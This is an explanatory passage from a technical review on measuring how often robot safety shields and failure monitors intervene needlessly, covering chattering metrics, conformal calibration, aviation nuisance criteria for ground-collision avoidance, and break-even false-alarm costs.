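A robot that brakes once for half a second moves very differently from one whose shield brakes and releases it ten times. The second robot is chattering, which can be hard to see in the share of steps or the average correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, who found that earlier work had described chattering only in words, propose measuring how fast the executed action changes:

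‖Δu‖ = √( Σₖ ‖R^½ (uₖ − uₖ₋₁) / δt‖² )

Here uₖ is the action executed at step k and δt is the duration of a step. The formula divides each change between consecutive actions by δt, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared results.

For a robot that receives ten speed commands per second, a single hard brake from 1 m/s to zero gives a value of 10 m/s². Slowing down in ten equal stages gives 3.2 m/s² because each change is small. If the command flips between 1 m/s and zero ten times, the value is 31.6 m/s².

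The measure needs a baseline, since a policy can be jerky even without a shield. Because the measure uses only executed actions, researchers can compute it for runs without a shield and see how much the shield added. Both runs need the same length and control rate. For example, the single hard brake would score 50 instead of 10 if the robot received 50 commands per second, because the same change would occur in a fifth of the time.

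In 2023, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used the measure on a real Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadrotor. The nominal policy was a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller with no learned parts. Its task was to fly the drone back and forth along a line, 1.5 m to each side of the centre, but the shield had to keep the drone within 0.75 m of the centre and below 0.5 m/s. The shield was a predictive safety filter. The standard version of this filter picks the safe action closest to the policy's current proposal at each step, without accounting for the corrections it will have to make later. With this version, the drone chattered at the limit.

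Their alternative simulates the controller over several coming steps and minimises the corrections for all of them together, with later steps counting less. The filter then starts to intervene earlier and more gently. Looking ten steps ahead instead of one reduced the drone's oscillation near the boundary from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm, measured from peak to peak. They flew five trials with each filter, and these are the averages:

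| Crazyflie, 497 steps per trial | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 1 step with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of the action (m/s) | 30.26 | 23.21 | 13.69 | 6.18 | 15.86 |
| Total correction (m) | 2.96 | 2.89 | 2.51 | 2.03 | 2.67 |
| Largest correction (m) | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Steps corrected by 10% or more | 76.0 | 81.0 | 175.4 | 194.2 | 299.4 |
| **Share of steps corrected** | 15.3% | 16.3% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 60.2% |

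Without any filter, the rate of change was 2.59 m/s. (The unit is metres per second because the action is a position.)

The ten-step filter had a much worse intervention rate than the one-step filter, correcting more than twice as many steps, but it did better on every other measure in the table. Its corrections were typically smaller. Dividing the total correction by the square root of the number of corrected steps gives a rough typical correction of about 15 cm for the ten-step filter, compared with about 34 cm for the one-step filter.

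The filter in the last column had a high intervention rate with less to justify it. It was a one-step filter with an added penalty on fast changes in the action, which applied even when the drone was in no danger. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simulated cart-pole following a fast but safe path. The one-step and multi-step filters did not intervene, while the filter with the smoothing penalty pulled the cart well off its path.

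To look further ahead, the filter must be able to simulate the policy, which it can do for a neural network but not for a human operator like the one who controlled the G1. Looking further ahead also takes more computation. In the cart-pole simulations, planning with a ten-step horizon took about 60% longer than with one step.

### Measuring changes to a plan

Some shields change a plan instead of a motor command. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) applies such a shield to a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that must cross cluttered ground without stepping on objects. A simple planner uses a user's input to propose where each foot should land, and a learned policy turns those footholds into joint movements. The shield sits between the planner and the policy. It simulates the next few footsteps and, if it predicts a collision, searches for safer footholds close to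 the planned ones.

One study measures interference mainly by tracking cost, the cumulative error between the planned footholds and those the shield passed on. In simulation, the best version of the shield had a tracking cost of 0.0086, averaged over ten random seeds. Two simpler shields, a barrier filter and a reachability filter that both modeled the robot as a unicycle, had higher tracking costs and more collisions.

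The tracking cost combines the frequency and size of overrides in one number, so a few long detours can score the same as many slight ones. If the errors simply add up, moving one foothold by 10 cm gives the same tracking cost as moving ten footholds by 1 cm each. The 10 cm move could make the robot stumble, while the 1 cm moves might be barely noticeable. The tracking cost also leaves out any delay in reaching the goal.

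The tracking cost also compares two plans and doesn't measure where the feet went. In simulation the robot still touched obstacles in roughly 30 time steps per episode, mostly because of how it swung its legs and took intermediate steps between safe footholds. Collisions can even increase as the tracking cost falls. When Shirwatkar and colleagues extended the simulated planning horizon from four footsteps to eight, the tracking cost of their best version fell from 0.009 to 0.006, but the number of time steps with a collision rose from 31.0 to 40.2. The longer search took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.23, so the robot was often following an outdated plan. A run with no shield has a tracking cost of zero by definition.

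Shirwatkar and colleagues plotted the tracking cost over time for representative trials on the physical Go2, with horizons of six and eight footsteps. The eight-footstep horizon gave a lower tracking cost but took about 400 ms per planning cycle, compared with 200 ms for six footsteps. They report that all hardware runs succeeded. An average intervention rate cannot be calculated from representative trials alone.

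### Comparing the hardware figures

Only two of these four hardware studies give figures that translate into a share of control steps:

| Robot and nominal policy | Shield | What the study counts | Denominator | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1, human operator, first position | barrier filter | changed commands | "eligible" cycles | 8.45% |
| Unitree G1, human operator, second position | barrier filter | changed commands | "eligible" cycles | 26.78% |
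| Crazyflie 2.0, linear-quadratic regulator | one-step predictive filter | corrections of 10% or more | 497 steps per trial | 15.3% |
| Crazyflie 2.0, linear-quadratic regulator | ten-step predictive filter | corrections of 10% or more | 497 steps per trial | 39.1% |
| Cart-pole, learned policy | blending shield | weight of the safe controller | none | plotted, falling |
| Unitree Go2, footstep planner and learned policy | predictive filter on footholds | tracking cost | none | plotted for representative trials |

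Neither study that reports a percentage used a learned policy. The table also can't be used to rank the G1's filter against the Crazyflie's, because one study counted changed commands without stating how large a change had to be to count, while the other ignored corrections below 10%.

Both experiments were designed to trigger the shield. The G1's operator pushed the tool towards the wrong switch in every round, and the Crazyflie's controller tried to fly twice as far from the centre as the shield allowed. This is a sensible way to check that a shield works, since it produces many overrides in a short test. But a robot doing ordinary work would approach its limits less often, so its intervention rate could be much lower than any percentage in the table.

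## How can a study tell a needless override from a needed one?

Suppose a shield stops a robot half a metre from a wall. The log records the blocked command to keep driving, but not what would have happened if the robot had followed it. The robot might have hit the wall, or the policy might have been about to turn away. A longer log would not show which would have happened, because it would lack this information for every override.

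Without relying on the shield, researchers have to determine what a refused action would have done. If they used the shield's own model, it would confirm every refusal. *LabGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for laboratory robots, avoids this circularity by rescoring runs offline with an outcome test independent of the guard.

### Trying out actions in simulation

In simulation, researchers can carry out an action with no shield and see what happens. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) did this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a ball that has to roll through a U-shaped maze with a block in a random position. Each action is a series of five pushes, and if a filter refuses an action, the ball brakes instead. They recorded 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions each. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes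 or while braking afterwards, and as safe otherwise. By this rule, 16.8% of the actions were hazards.

The test includes braking because an action can end without a collision but leave the ball moving too fast to stop. If the ball could not have stopped in front of the block but could have swerved around it, the action is still labelled a hazard, and overriding it counts as needed. This can therefore undercount needless overrides, especially for a robot that steers better than it brakes.

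The braking also has to last long enough to reveal any collision. Mootz and colleagues checked 2,500 rollouts, and in every one the ball had come to rest and touched nothing afterward. One trial per action is enough in their simulation because the ball always responds to the same push in the same way, but on a physical robot the same action might end safely in nine trials and badly in one.

### The overlap: what a filter cannot tell apart

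Researchers can also use labelled actions to measure how much a filter over-blocks because of the information it receives. The planner in the maze uses a world model, a neural network that predicts how the scene will change after an action. The world model first compresses the camera images and motion readings into a list of numbers called a latent. A filter that reads only the latent must treat two situations with the same latent alike, even if the block is in the ball's path in only one of them.

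Two recorded situations almost never have exactly the same latent, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and similar actions into cells. A transition is one action taken in one situation, and they define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard.

For example, 100 safe transitions and 10 hazards might fall into four cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
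|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 5 |

Cells B, C and D each contain a hazard, and together they hold 50 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and must not accept any of the ten hazards has to refuse all three cells. Cell B contains only one hazard, but refusing it also refuses 30 safe transitions. Refusing C and D adds another 15 and 5. The filter can accept cell A, so the smallest share of safe transitions it can refuse is 50%.

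The proof for any number of cells works the same way. If cell j holds aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards, a filter that misses nothing has to refuse every cell in which bⱼ is at least 1. The share of safe transitions it refuses is then at least

D₀ = (sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells)

which is the overlap. A filter that refuses those cells and no others reaches this minimum exactly.

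The minimum depends heavily on the requirement that the filter miss no hazards. In the example, a filter allowed to miss one hazard in ten would accept cell B and refuse only 20% of the safe transitions.

Mootz and colleagues measured the overlap for three existing designs:

- The planner's latent: the filter reads the latent of a world model trained without safety labels.
- The jointly trained latent: the world model also learns to predict the safety labels, and the planner and the filter would share its latent.
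- The separate safety latent: the world model stays as it was, and a second network, trained only on safety labels, produces a latent for the filter.

They sorted the latents into 100 groups and the actions into nine, which makes 900 cells. The overlap was 96–97% for the planner's latent, 94–96% for the jointly trained latent and 44–46% for the separate safety latent.

An overlap means little without the number of cells, because it would be 100% with a single cell and zero if each cell held only one transition. When Mootz and colleagues doubled the number of latent groups to 200, the three overlaps fell to 84–86%, 78–81% and 37%. The separate safety latent had the lowest overlap at all three resolutions they tried.

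The overlap also doesn't predict how many safe actions a filter will block in practice. The filters that Mootz and colleagues ran in the maze used a trained classifier, which can give different outputs within one cell, and they were allowed to miss a small share of unsafe actions. With the planner's latent, such a filter blocked 30% of safe actions, even though the overlap was 96%.

### Comparing filters at the same miss rate

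Any filter can block fewer safe actions if it misses more hazards, so over-blocking rates are comparable only between filters with the same miss rate. Mootz and colleagues fixed the miss rate with conformal calibration, a statistical method for choosing a threshold.

Their classifier gives each proposed action a danger score, and the filter refuses the action if the score reaches the threshold. To set the threshold, they scored n hazards that the classifier had not seen in training. For a permitted miss rate δ, they multiplied δ by n + 1, rounded down to a whole number k, and used the k-th smallest score as the threshold. With 598 hazards and a permitted miss rate of 2%, the product was 11.98, so the threshold was the 11th smallest score.

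This works because a new hazard of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking. The filter misses it only if it takes one of the lowest 11 places, which has a probability of 11/599, or 1.8%. The argument holds for any classifier, but a poor one gives many safe actions high scores, so the filter has to refuse more of them to meet the same limit.

The new hazard must come from the same source as the calibration hazards. Successive actions in one episode resemble each other, so Mootz and colleagues took only one hazard from each calibration episode. For k to be at least 1, the method needs at least 49 calibration hazards for a 2% limit and 499 for a 0.2% limit. These are easy to collect in a simulator, but on hardware each one would be an action that led to a collision or would have led to one.

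In the maze, these shares of safe actions were refused at different permitted miss rates:

| Filter reads | 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent | 66.8% | 40.2% | 30.2% | 19.5% | 10.5% | 4.1% |
| Jointly trained latent | 64.3% | 42.7% | 31.8% | 19.6% | 10.9% | 4.2% |
| Separate safety latent | 28.0% | 20.5% | 16.1% | 11.4% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Full simulator state | 60.0% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 16.3% | 9.2% | 5.0% |

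At a permitted miss rate of 2%, the filter with the separate safety latent refused about half as many safe actions as the other two designs. Its advantage shrank as the permitted miss rate rose and was gone at 20%. Comparing the planner's latent at 10% with the separate safety latent at 2% would have reversed the result, with refusal rates of 10.5% and 16.1% respectively.

The recordings contained five times as many safe actions as hazards. As a result, at the 2% level, roughly 60% of the actions refused with the planner's latent were safe, compared with about 45% for the separate safety latent.

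Other studies have also found that testing each filter at only one setting can mislead. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026), three safety rules gave very different results at small fixed margins, but similar trade-offs between safety and task success when each was tested over its own range of margins. *CoreSense* (2026), which decides whether a robot should go ahead with a task, reports the two error rates separately and tests partly on recorded data from real robots. It chooses each threshold on one part of the data and measures the errors on another, so tuning to the test cases can't make a threshold look good.

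Two filters can have the same overall miss rate but miss different hazards. All three maze filters missed about 2% of hazards overall, but among hazards caused by the block, the filter using the planner's latent missed 15.3%, the one using the jointly trained latent missed 11.6%, and the one using the separate safety latent missed 2.9%. Walls cause most of the hazards and never move, so a filter can meet the overall limit without detecting the block.

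Mootz and colleagues confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, which made the same action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. When the filter used the planner's latent, it treated both scenes the same way in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116. When it used the separate safety latent, it refused the hazardous action and accepted the safe one in 86% of the pairs.

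### Does frequent braking mean over-blocking?

Next, Mootz and colleagues ran the planner with each filter at the 2% level, using the same 150 combinations of start, goal and block position each time. The block cut off the goal in 41 of them, so the first three columns below cover only the other 109. A stall here is an episode that neither reached the goal nor ended in a collision within 60 actions.

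| Filter reads | Braked at least once | Stalled | Reached goal | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent | 79% | 61% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 81% | 68% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety latent | 57% | 22% | 72% | 6% | 1% |
| Full simulator state | 50% | 22% | 74% | 3% | 0% |

The last row shows a reference filter that reads the block's exact position from the simulator. Comparing a filter with a better-informed one is another way to look for needless overrides, since the less-informed filter's extra refusals may come from missing information.

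The reference filter still braked in half of the episodes. Much of that braking was unavoidable, because without a filter, 28% of the episodes with a reachable goal ended in a collision, and a filter can prevent a collision only by overriding the policy. If a shield intervenes in half of a robot's runs, it may therefore be blocking too much, or the policy may often be steering toward collisions.

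But the reference filter also makes mistakes. At the 2% level it refused 26% of safe actions, more than the filter with the separate safety latent. Like the others, it is a trained classifier, so it can misclassify actions even when given the exact position of everything. If researchers labelled an override as needed whenever this reference agreed with it, they would miss many needless ones. A reference can supply labels only if its decisions are exact, as they are for the small grid shield whose game can be solved completely.

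The filter with the separate safety latent let the ball hit a wall in 6% of episodes, more often than the other filters. Stalling probably explains part of the difference, since a stalled ball can't hit anything. Also, the 2% limit applied to random actions, which differ from those the planner proposes. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that a conformal guarantee covers the monitor's score and does not prove that the system is safe when conditions change. This filter also used a different classifier in the planner runs, one that refused 19.4% of safe test actions instead of 16.1%.

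Mootz and colleagues tested one world model in one simulated maze, and leave hardware to future work.

### Running the shield on safe demonstrations

Researchers can also avoid guessing at outcomes by having the shield check each action in a recording of a person steering a robot safely through a task. The robot took those actions and stayed out of danger afterwards, so any refusal is needless, unless the robot was merely lucky. This test also identifies needless refusals that a braking test would count as needed, such as when the person swerved around an obstacle too close to stop for.

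Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) made this check in *SAFEMANIP*, a benchmark for simulated robot arms. Their monitor flags violations of temporal-logic rules but never overrides the robot. In human demonstrations of kitchen tasks, it flagged 0.73% of instances (an instance is one rule applied to one episode), compared with 6.6% when learned policies did the tasks. For tabletop tasks, the figures were 0.10% and 0.8%.

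Those low rates make it unlikely that the monitor was flagging everything. A person reviewed all 81 flags to check for false alarms and confirmed every one as a real violation, so the 0.73% is not a false alarm rate. Human operators sometimes bump into fixtures or put objects down too hard, even when they complete the task. Without the review, these mistakes could easily have been counted as the monitor's errors.

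The same procedure suits a shield because it needs only recorded states and actions, so the shield never has to take control. Researchers would first remove any unsafe moments from the demonstrations, then count the actions the shield rejects in the rest. They can also use the reviewed cases to check the shield's settings. When Huang and colleagues increased how long the monitor allowed a forbidden contact from 20 frames (one second) to 40, its agreement with the reviewer fell from 100% to 75%. Changing any of six other thresholds made no difference.

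A shield that accepts everything would pass this test perfectly, so the test also needs recordings of unsafe behaviour. Huang and colleagues checked for missed unsafe behaviour much less thoroughly, reviewing only 19 instances that the monitor had not flagged.

People also tend to steer well clear of obstacles, so a shield may block a far larger share of actions from a policy that moves closer to obstacles than from a person. Demonstrations that pass close to obstacles without touching them would test the shield where it is more likely to be wrong.

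On a physical robot, the recordings must include whatever information the shield needs. The monitor in *SAFEMANIP* reads exact object positions and contacts from the simulator, and Huang and colleagues note that on hardware these would have to come from noisy sensors. A refusal that looks needless could then be caused by sensor error rather than by the safety rule.

### Labelling overrides on a physical robot

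A simulator can return to the exact moment of an override and try the refused action, but a physical robot cannot. Hardware studies can use three partial substitutes for this test.

A study can record which of the policy's actions the shield would refuse, but let the robot carry them all out. If the robot carries out a refused action and continues without a collision, the refusal was needless. This method is acceptable only if a collision would do no harm, for example at low speed among foam obstacles, with a person ready to press a stop button.

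A collision is harder to interpret, because the action that made it unavoidable may have come several steps earlier. Researchers have to know the robot's braking distance to work out which refusals were needed. After the first refusal, the robot may also go where an enforced shield would have stopped it from going. For example, it could spend 30 steps close to an obstacle and collect 30 refusals, when a real override would have turned it away after one. Counting only the first refusal in each approach avoids this overcounting.

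Slowing the robot down to make the test safe also changes when the shield intervenes. A robot at half speed needs only a quarter of the distance to stop, so an over-blocking rate measured at reduced speed may not apply at full speed.

Researchers can compare two versions of a shield on the same proposed commands by letting one control the robot while the other only writes to a log. The extra computation can be small. On the physical G1 humanoid that Liu and colleagues tested, solving for a corrected command took about 0.5 ms of a nominal 20 ms control cycle. The whole loop took about 9 ms on average, although it sometimes overran. The two logs would show where the shields disagree, but researchers would still need an outcome to decide which was right.

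Researchers can test whether an override was needed by setting a simulator to the state the robot recorded just before the override, carrying out the blocked action and seeing whether a collision follows. The reliability of this test depends on the simulator's accuracy, and small errors matter most near the safety boundary, where most disputed overrides happen.

Suppose a robot can brake at 1 m/s² in the simulator but only 0.8 m/s² in reality. It is 0.65 m from a wall, and the shield blocks a command to drive another 0.1 m at 1 m/s. In the simulator, the robot would have 0.55 m left and need 0.5 m to stop, so the override looks needless. The real robot would need 0.625 m and would hit the wall. Repeating the replay with several plausible braking strengths would show that this case is uncertain.

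A study can estimate how often overrides are needless by starting the robot from the same marked position many times, with the shield in control in some runs and only logging in others. If the shield overrides the policy in all ten runs it controls, and the robot collides in three of ten logging-only runs, then the shield was probably unnecessary in about seven of its ten runs. This method can't identify which seven, so it doesn't label individual overrides.

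It also assumes that the runs match. Mootz and colleagues could give every filter identical starts because their runs were simulated. A physical robot never starts in exactly the same place twice, and its battery level, the lighting and any randomness in its policy can also change how a run unfolds.

### How aircraft engineers recognise a nuisance

Aircraft engineers have faced the same problem for decades. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system takes control when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground, then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force introduced one on the F-16 in 2014. Engineers call a needless activation a nuisance, and they take nuisances seriously because a pilot can switch the system off in response. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* that pilots quickly learned to ignore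 or disable earlier warning systems that raised too many false alarms.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* gives avoiding nuisance activations a higher priority than recovering the aircraft. It describes using a pilot-activated recovery system to develop criteria for what counts as a nuisance. A robot study could similarly ask an operator to press a button whenever they think the robot needs to be stopped, then compare those moments with the shield's overrides.

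The standard description of a nuisance-free activation is "timely and aggressive", meaning that the system intervenes as late and as hard as it can. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (Altunkaya and Ozkol, 2025) states this criterion mathematically. The aircraft's closest approach to the ground must equal a preset buffer, and at least one control must be at its limit until that point.

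A study can check whether an override came too early from a recording of it, without knowing what the pilot would have done. A full-effort recovery that only just stays clear of the buffer could not have started later, while one that leaves plenty of room started early. For example, a robot moving at 1 m/s that starts braking at full strength 0.9 m from a wall and stops after 0.5 m has 0.4 m to spare, so its shield could have waited another 0.4 seconds.

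Shields that correct early and gently fail this test by design. The ten-step filter on the Crazyflie drone would count as a nuisance, although it greatly reduced the drone's oscillation. The test is partly based on how pilots react. Altunkaya and Ozkol explain that a pilot may see a weak intervention as unnecessary, knowing that they could have recovered later with a sharper manoeuvre. That reason doesn't apply to a robot with a learned policy, so the test best suits shields that replace an action only at the last moment.

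LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration called *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, propose three categories for small private aircraft:

- A warranted activation clears a real threat shortly before a pilot's own recovery would require excessive skill or put too much load on the aircraft.
- A nuisance activation happens when the system works as designed but acts too early or unnecessarily, for predictable reasons.
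- An erroneous activation has no obvious cause, or comes much too early because of a fault such as an error in the terrain map.

Separating nuisances from errors would help with robots too, since a designer might fix nuisances by reducing a safety margin and errors by repairing a sensor. LeClair and colleagues judge timing by the available reaction time, which is how long a pilot could still wait before starting to recover. Based on limited flight tests, they consider activations with 4 to 10 seconds left acceptable for a disoriented civilian pilot, a much looser standard than requiring the system to wait until the last moment. Their goal is at most one nuisance per 1,000 flight hours when cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountainous ground, and at most one per ten hours in continuous low flight.

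A large aviation study also tested a safety system without letting it take control. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) ran NASA's system on recordings of real flights by Cessna 172s, a common light aircraft. The recordings covered 8,241 flight segments from four months of 2021, about 3,377 hours in all. The system would have activated at least once in 34% of the segments and 6,757 times in total, or about twice per flight hour. Most of these activations would have been near runways, where pilots fly low on purpose.

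Hook and colleagues also used the recordings to test a design change. NASA's system can suppress activations inside rectangular zones around known runways. They ran the system on the same 2,318 flight segments with and without this feature, which cut activations from 3,482 to 1,819. The comparison was fair because both versions ran on the same flights, which is almost impossible to arrange with two separate sets of trials.

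Hook and colleagues call the activations unrequired in their summary, but the individual flights they examined were less clear-cut. On one training flight, they judged several activations warranted because the pilot was practising emergency landings away from any recorded runway. In other cases, bad data caused the activation when the recorded altitude suddenly dropped to almost zero. They also had to estimate each aircraft's bank angle and other missing values from its position and speed, without allowing for wind. The 34% is therefore the share of flights with a possible nuisance activation, and finding the true share would require reviewing each activation. Even then, the later activations in a flight would be doubtful, because a real system would have changed the aircraft's course the first time it took control.

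## What does a needless override cost?

A needless override may make a robot brake for half a second, or it may ruin the task and force someone to set everything up again. An over-blocking rate counts both the same. To decide whether a shield is worth having, designers have to estimate the harm its mistakes cause and compare it with the harm from the failures it prevents.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in simulation for failure monitors. A failure monitor watches a robot arm and raises an alarm when it predicts that the arm won't finish its task. The main response *RESCUE* studies is to stop the attempt, reset the scene and start again. A shield judges whether single actions are dangerous, and often hands control back within moments. The method of estimating the loss from an intervention works for both monitors and shields, but the tolerable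 error rates in *RESCUE* apply only to stopping and resetting.

### Continuing or intervening from the same moment

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues test whether an intervention helps, rather than whether it was needed. They save the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps. Later they restore a saved state and run it forward several times. In some runs the policy continues, and in others a scripted recovery comes first, in which the arm freezes, may put down what it is holding, and backs away. The difference in success between the two sets of runs shows how much the recovery helped or hurt at that moment.

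Two vision-language-action policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, attempted simulated tabletop tasks with added disturbances such as sensor noise. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times. Only 14 of those failures had a saved moment from which the policy, left alone, had at least an even chance of succeeding. With a scripted recovery, 33 did. But for a deliberately weakened version of the same policy, the recovery lowered the count from 50 of 51 failures to 43.

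A high risk of failure therefore doesn't mean that intervening will help. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found the same with language-model agents in a text-based household simulation (*Calibration Is Not Control*). When the predicted failure risk was above 70%, handing over to an expert was the best choice in 46% of situations. Giving up was best in another 48%, because the expert would have failed too.

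### The break-even false-alarm rate

Stopping and resetting doesn't need restored states, because its cost follows from ordinary logs. The break-even false-alarm rate is the share of otherwise successful attempts that a monitor can stop before it costs more than never intervening. This example measures all costs in time steps:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | share of attempts that fail if nobody intervenes | 10% |
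| d | share of failures the monitor catches | 80% |
| T_f | length of a failed attempt | 220 steps |
| t_d | when the monitor catches a failure | step 100 |
| T_s | length of a successful attempt | 120 steps |
| t_fa | when a false alarm occurs | step 60 |
| R | cost of a reset | 220 steps |

Let C be the average cost of completing the task if nobody intervenes. A successful attempt costs T_s. A failed one costs T_f, plus a reset, plus C again because the robot has to start over. So C = (1 − p) T_s + p (T_f + R + C), which gives

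C = T_s + (p / (1 − p)) × (T_f + R)

In the example, C is 120 + (0.1 / 0.9) × 440, or about 169 steps.

Catching a failure saves T_f − t_d steps. It doesn't save the reset, which a failed attempt needs anyway. A false alarm costs a reset and a new attempt, R + C, minus the T_s − t_fa steps that the robot no longer has to spend finishing the old one. (The new attempt costs C whether or not the monitor is running, because at break-even both strategies cost the same.) The savings and the costs are equal when

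p × d × (T_f − t_d) = (1 − p) × f\* × (R + C − (T_s − t_fa))

and solving for the break-even rate f\* gives

f\* = (p / (1 − p)) × d (T_f − t_d) / (R + C − (T_s − t_fa))

Out of 1,000 attempts in the example, 100 fail. The monitor catches 80 of these and saves 120 steps each time, or 9,600 steps in total. Each false alarm adds 220 + 169 − 60, or about 329 steps, so false alarms in about 29 of the 900 successful attempts (3.2%) cancel the saving.

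The better the policy, the fewer false alarms the monitor can raise before it wastes more steps than it saves. If only 5% of attempts failed, the break-even rate would be 1.7%. Late alarms also lower the break-even rate. A monitor that caught failures at step 200 would save only 20 steps each time, and its break-even rate would be about 0.5%.

### How the monitors did

An ideal detector would recognise every failure at the very start. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate that even this detector would cost more than never intervening if it stopped more than 2.8–3.3% of successful attempts with OpenVLA-OFT, or 2.0–2.4% with π0.5. In the example above, the limit for an ideal detector would be 7.4%. Their limits are lower mainly because they assume that a reset costs as much as ten typical successful attempts.

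One of their monitors raises an alarm when the gripper hasn't moved more than a centimetre for a while. They tuned it to stop 5% of successful attempts, but on new OpenVLA-OFT runs it stopped 7.25%. To break even, it could have stopped only 1.01%, because it didn't catch failures until step 133 on average. Using it raised the expected cost of a completed task by about 28%. Using the monitor was still worse than not using it when they lowered the cost of a reset to that of two typical attempts.

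They then judged 15 combinations of a monitor and a test set in two ways. Five standard criteria for detection and timing gave 75 verdicts, of which 61 were favourable. None of the 15 cost comparisons showed a gain over never intervening. The verdicts and comparisons share monitors and runs, so they are not 75 or 15 independent tests.

The detection scores were high partly because every failure in the study was a timeout at step 220. Counting steps alone perfectly separated failed runs from successful ones, without any information about what the robot was doing. When the gripper monitor could use only the early part of each run, its score fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

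With the weakened policies, using a learned monitor to stop the robot had a lower average cost than never intervening in three of six evaluations. The reduction was largest where 34% of attempts failed, as the formula predicts.

### When a failure breaks something

A timeout wastes time but damages nothing, and the cost model in *RESCUE* counts only time and resets. Shields mostly exist to prevent collisions, which can be far worse. Suppose that failures in the example also cause damage, and that an alarm at step 100 comes early enough to prevent it. The saving from each caught failure then grows by the damage avoided, but C also grows because a new attempt may end in a collision.

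| Average damage per failure | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| none | 3.2% |
| 1 reset (220 steps) | 8.6% |
| 10 resets (2,200 steps) | 36% |
| 100 resets (22,000 steps) | 71% |

Collisions can matter even if only some failures cause them. If one failure in ten causes damage worth 100 resets, the average damage per failure is worth ten resets and the break-even rate is 36%. A monitor that overrides far too often for an arm stacking foam blocks could be worth using on an arm working next to glassware.

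The rate in this example never exceeds 80%, the share of failures the monitor catches, however high the damage. A monitor that also stopped 80% of the successful attempts would be no better than one that stopped attempts at random, and the robot would have as many collisions per completed task as it would with no monitor. This limit exists because the robot has to start over after a stop, so it doesn't apply to a shield that brakes briefly and lets the robot continue the same attempt.

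In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 in simulation with injected faults, such as commands rotated by 90 degrees, and locked the arm when a monitor raised an alarm. Out of 180 runs, the number in which the arm left its permitted workspace fell from 83 to 19, while the number of completed tasks fell from 12 to 10. Stopping the arm prevented few completions because few of these runs would have succeeded anyway. It was worthwhile unless a completed task was worth more than 32 prevented exits.

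### Overrides that don't end the attempt

*RESCUE* reports false alarms per attempt, while a shield's over-blocking rate is per action. If every refusal led to a reset, a shield allowed to interrupt 3.2% of successful 120-step attempts could make only about one needless refusal in 3,600 steps. The maze filters that Mootz and colleagues compared refused safe actions far more often, but could still be useful because a refusal only made the ball brake.

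Designers can adapt the formula by replacing the steps lost to a false alarm with the steps lost to a single override. Suppose a needless override delays the robot by five steps and has a 1% chance of ruining the attempt. The average loss is 5 + 0.01 × 329, or about 8 steps. The 9,600 steps saved in the example would offset about 1,160 needless overrides instead of 29.

The harm done by a needless override depends largely on the fallback, as Landeg and Tambe (2026) found in simulation in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*. When their detector predicts failure, the arm retraces its recent motion and the policy tries again. Without this backtracking, the policy π0.5 completed 94.7% of a set of long tasks. Retreats of 50 steps raised success by 0.84 percentage points. With the same detector and threshold, retreats of 50 to 150 steps lowered it by 1.92 points, possibly because the longer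 retreats used up the time allowed for the task.

Landeg and Tambe also give a way to count the cost in successes instead of time. If a share F of attempts fails and a share S succeeds without help, and the intervention rescues a share c of the failures but spoils a share b of the successes, then

change in success rate = cF − bS

On one set of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 99.2% of the time, so a shield that spoiled 1% of those successes would lower the success rate even if it rescued every failure. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) had already derived this trade-off between rescued failures and spoiled successes for language-model agents. One of their monitors predicted failures well but lowered an agent's success rate by 26 percentage points.

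A shield study can isolate the effect of the fallback by changing only the fallback. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* does this in simulation, comparing fallbacks with the same safety rule and margin and matched random seeds.

### What stops cost in a factory

The closest measurements on physical robots come from factory cells where people work next to robot arms, though these arms don't run learned policies. A laser scanner slows the arm when someone comes near and stops it when they enter a protective zone. With each stop, the arm loses the time it takes to brake, restart and get back up to speed.

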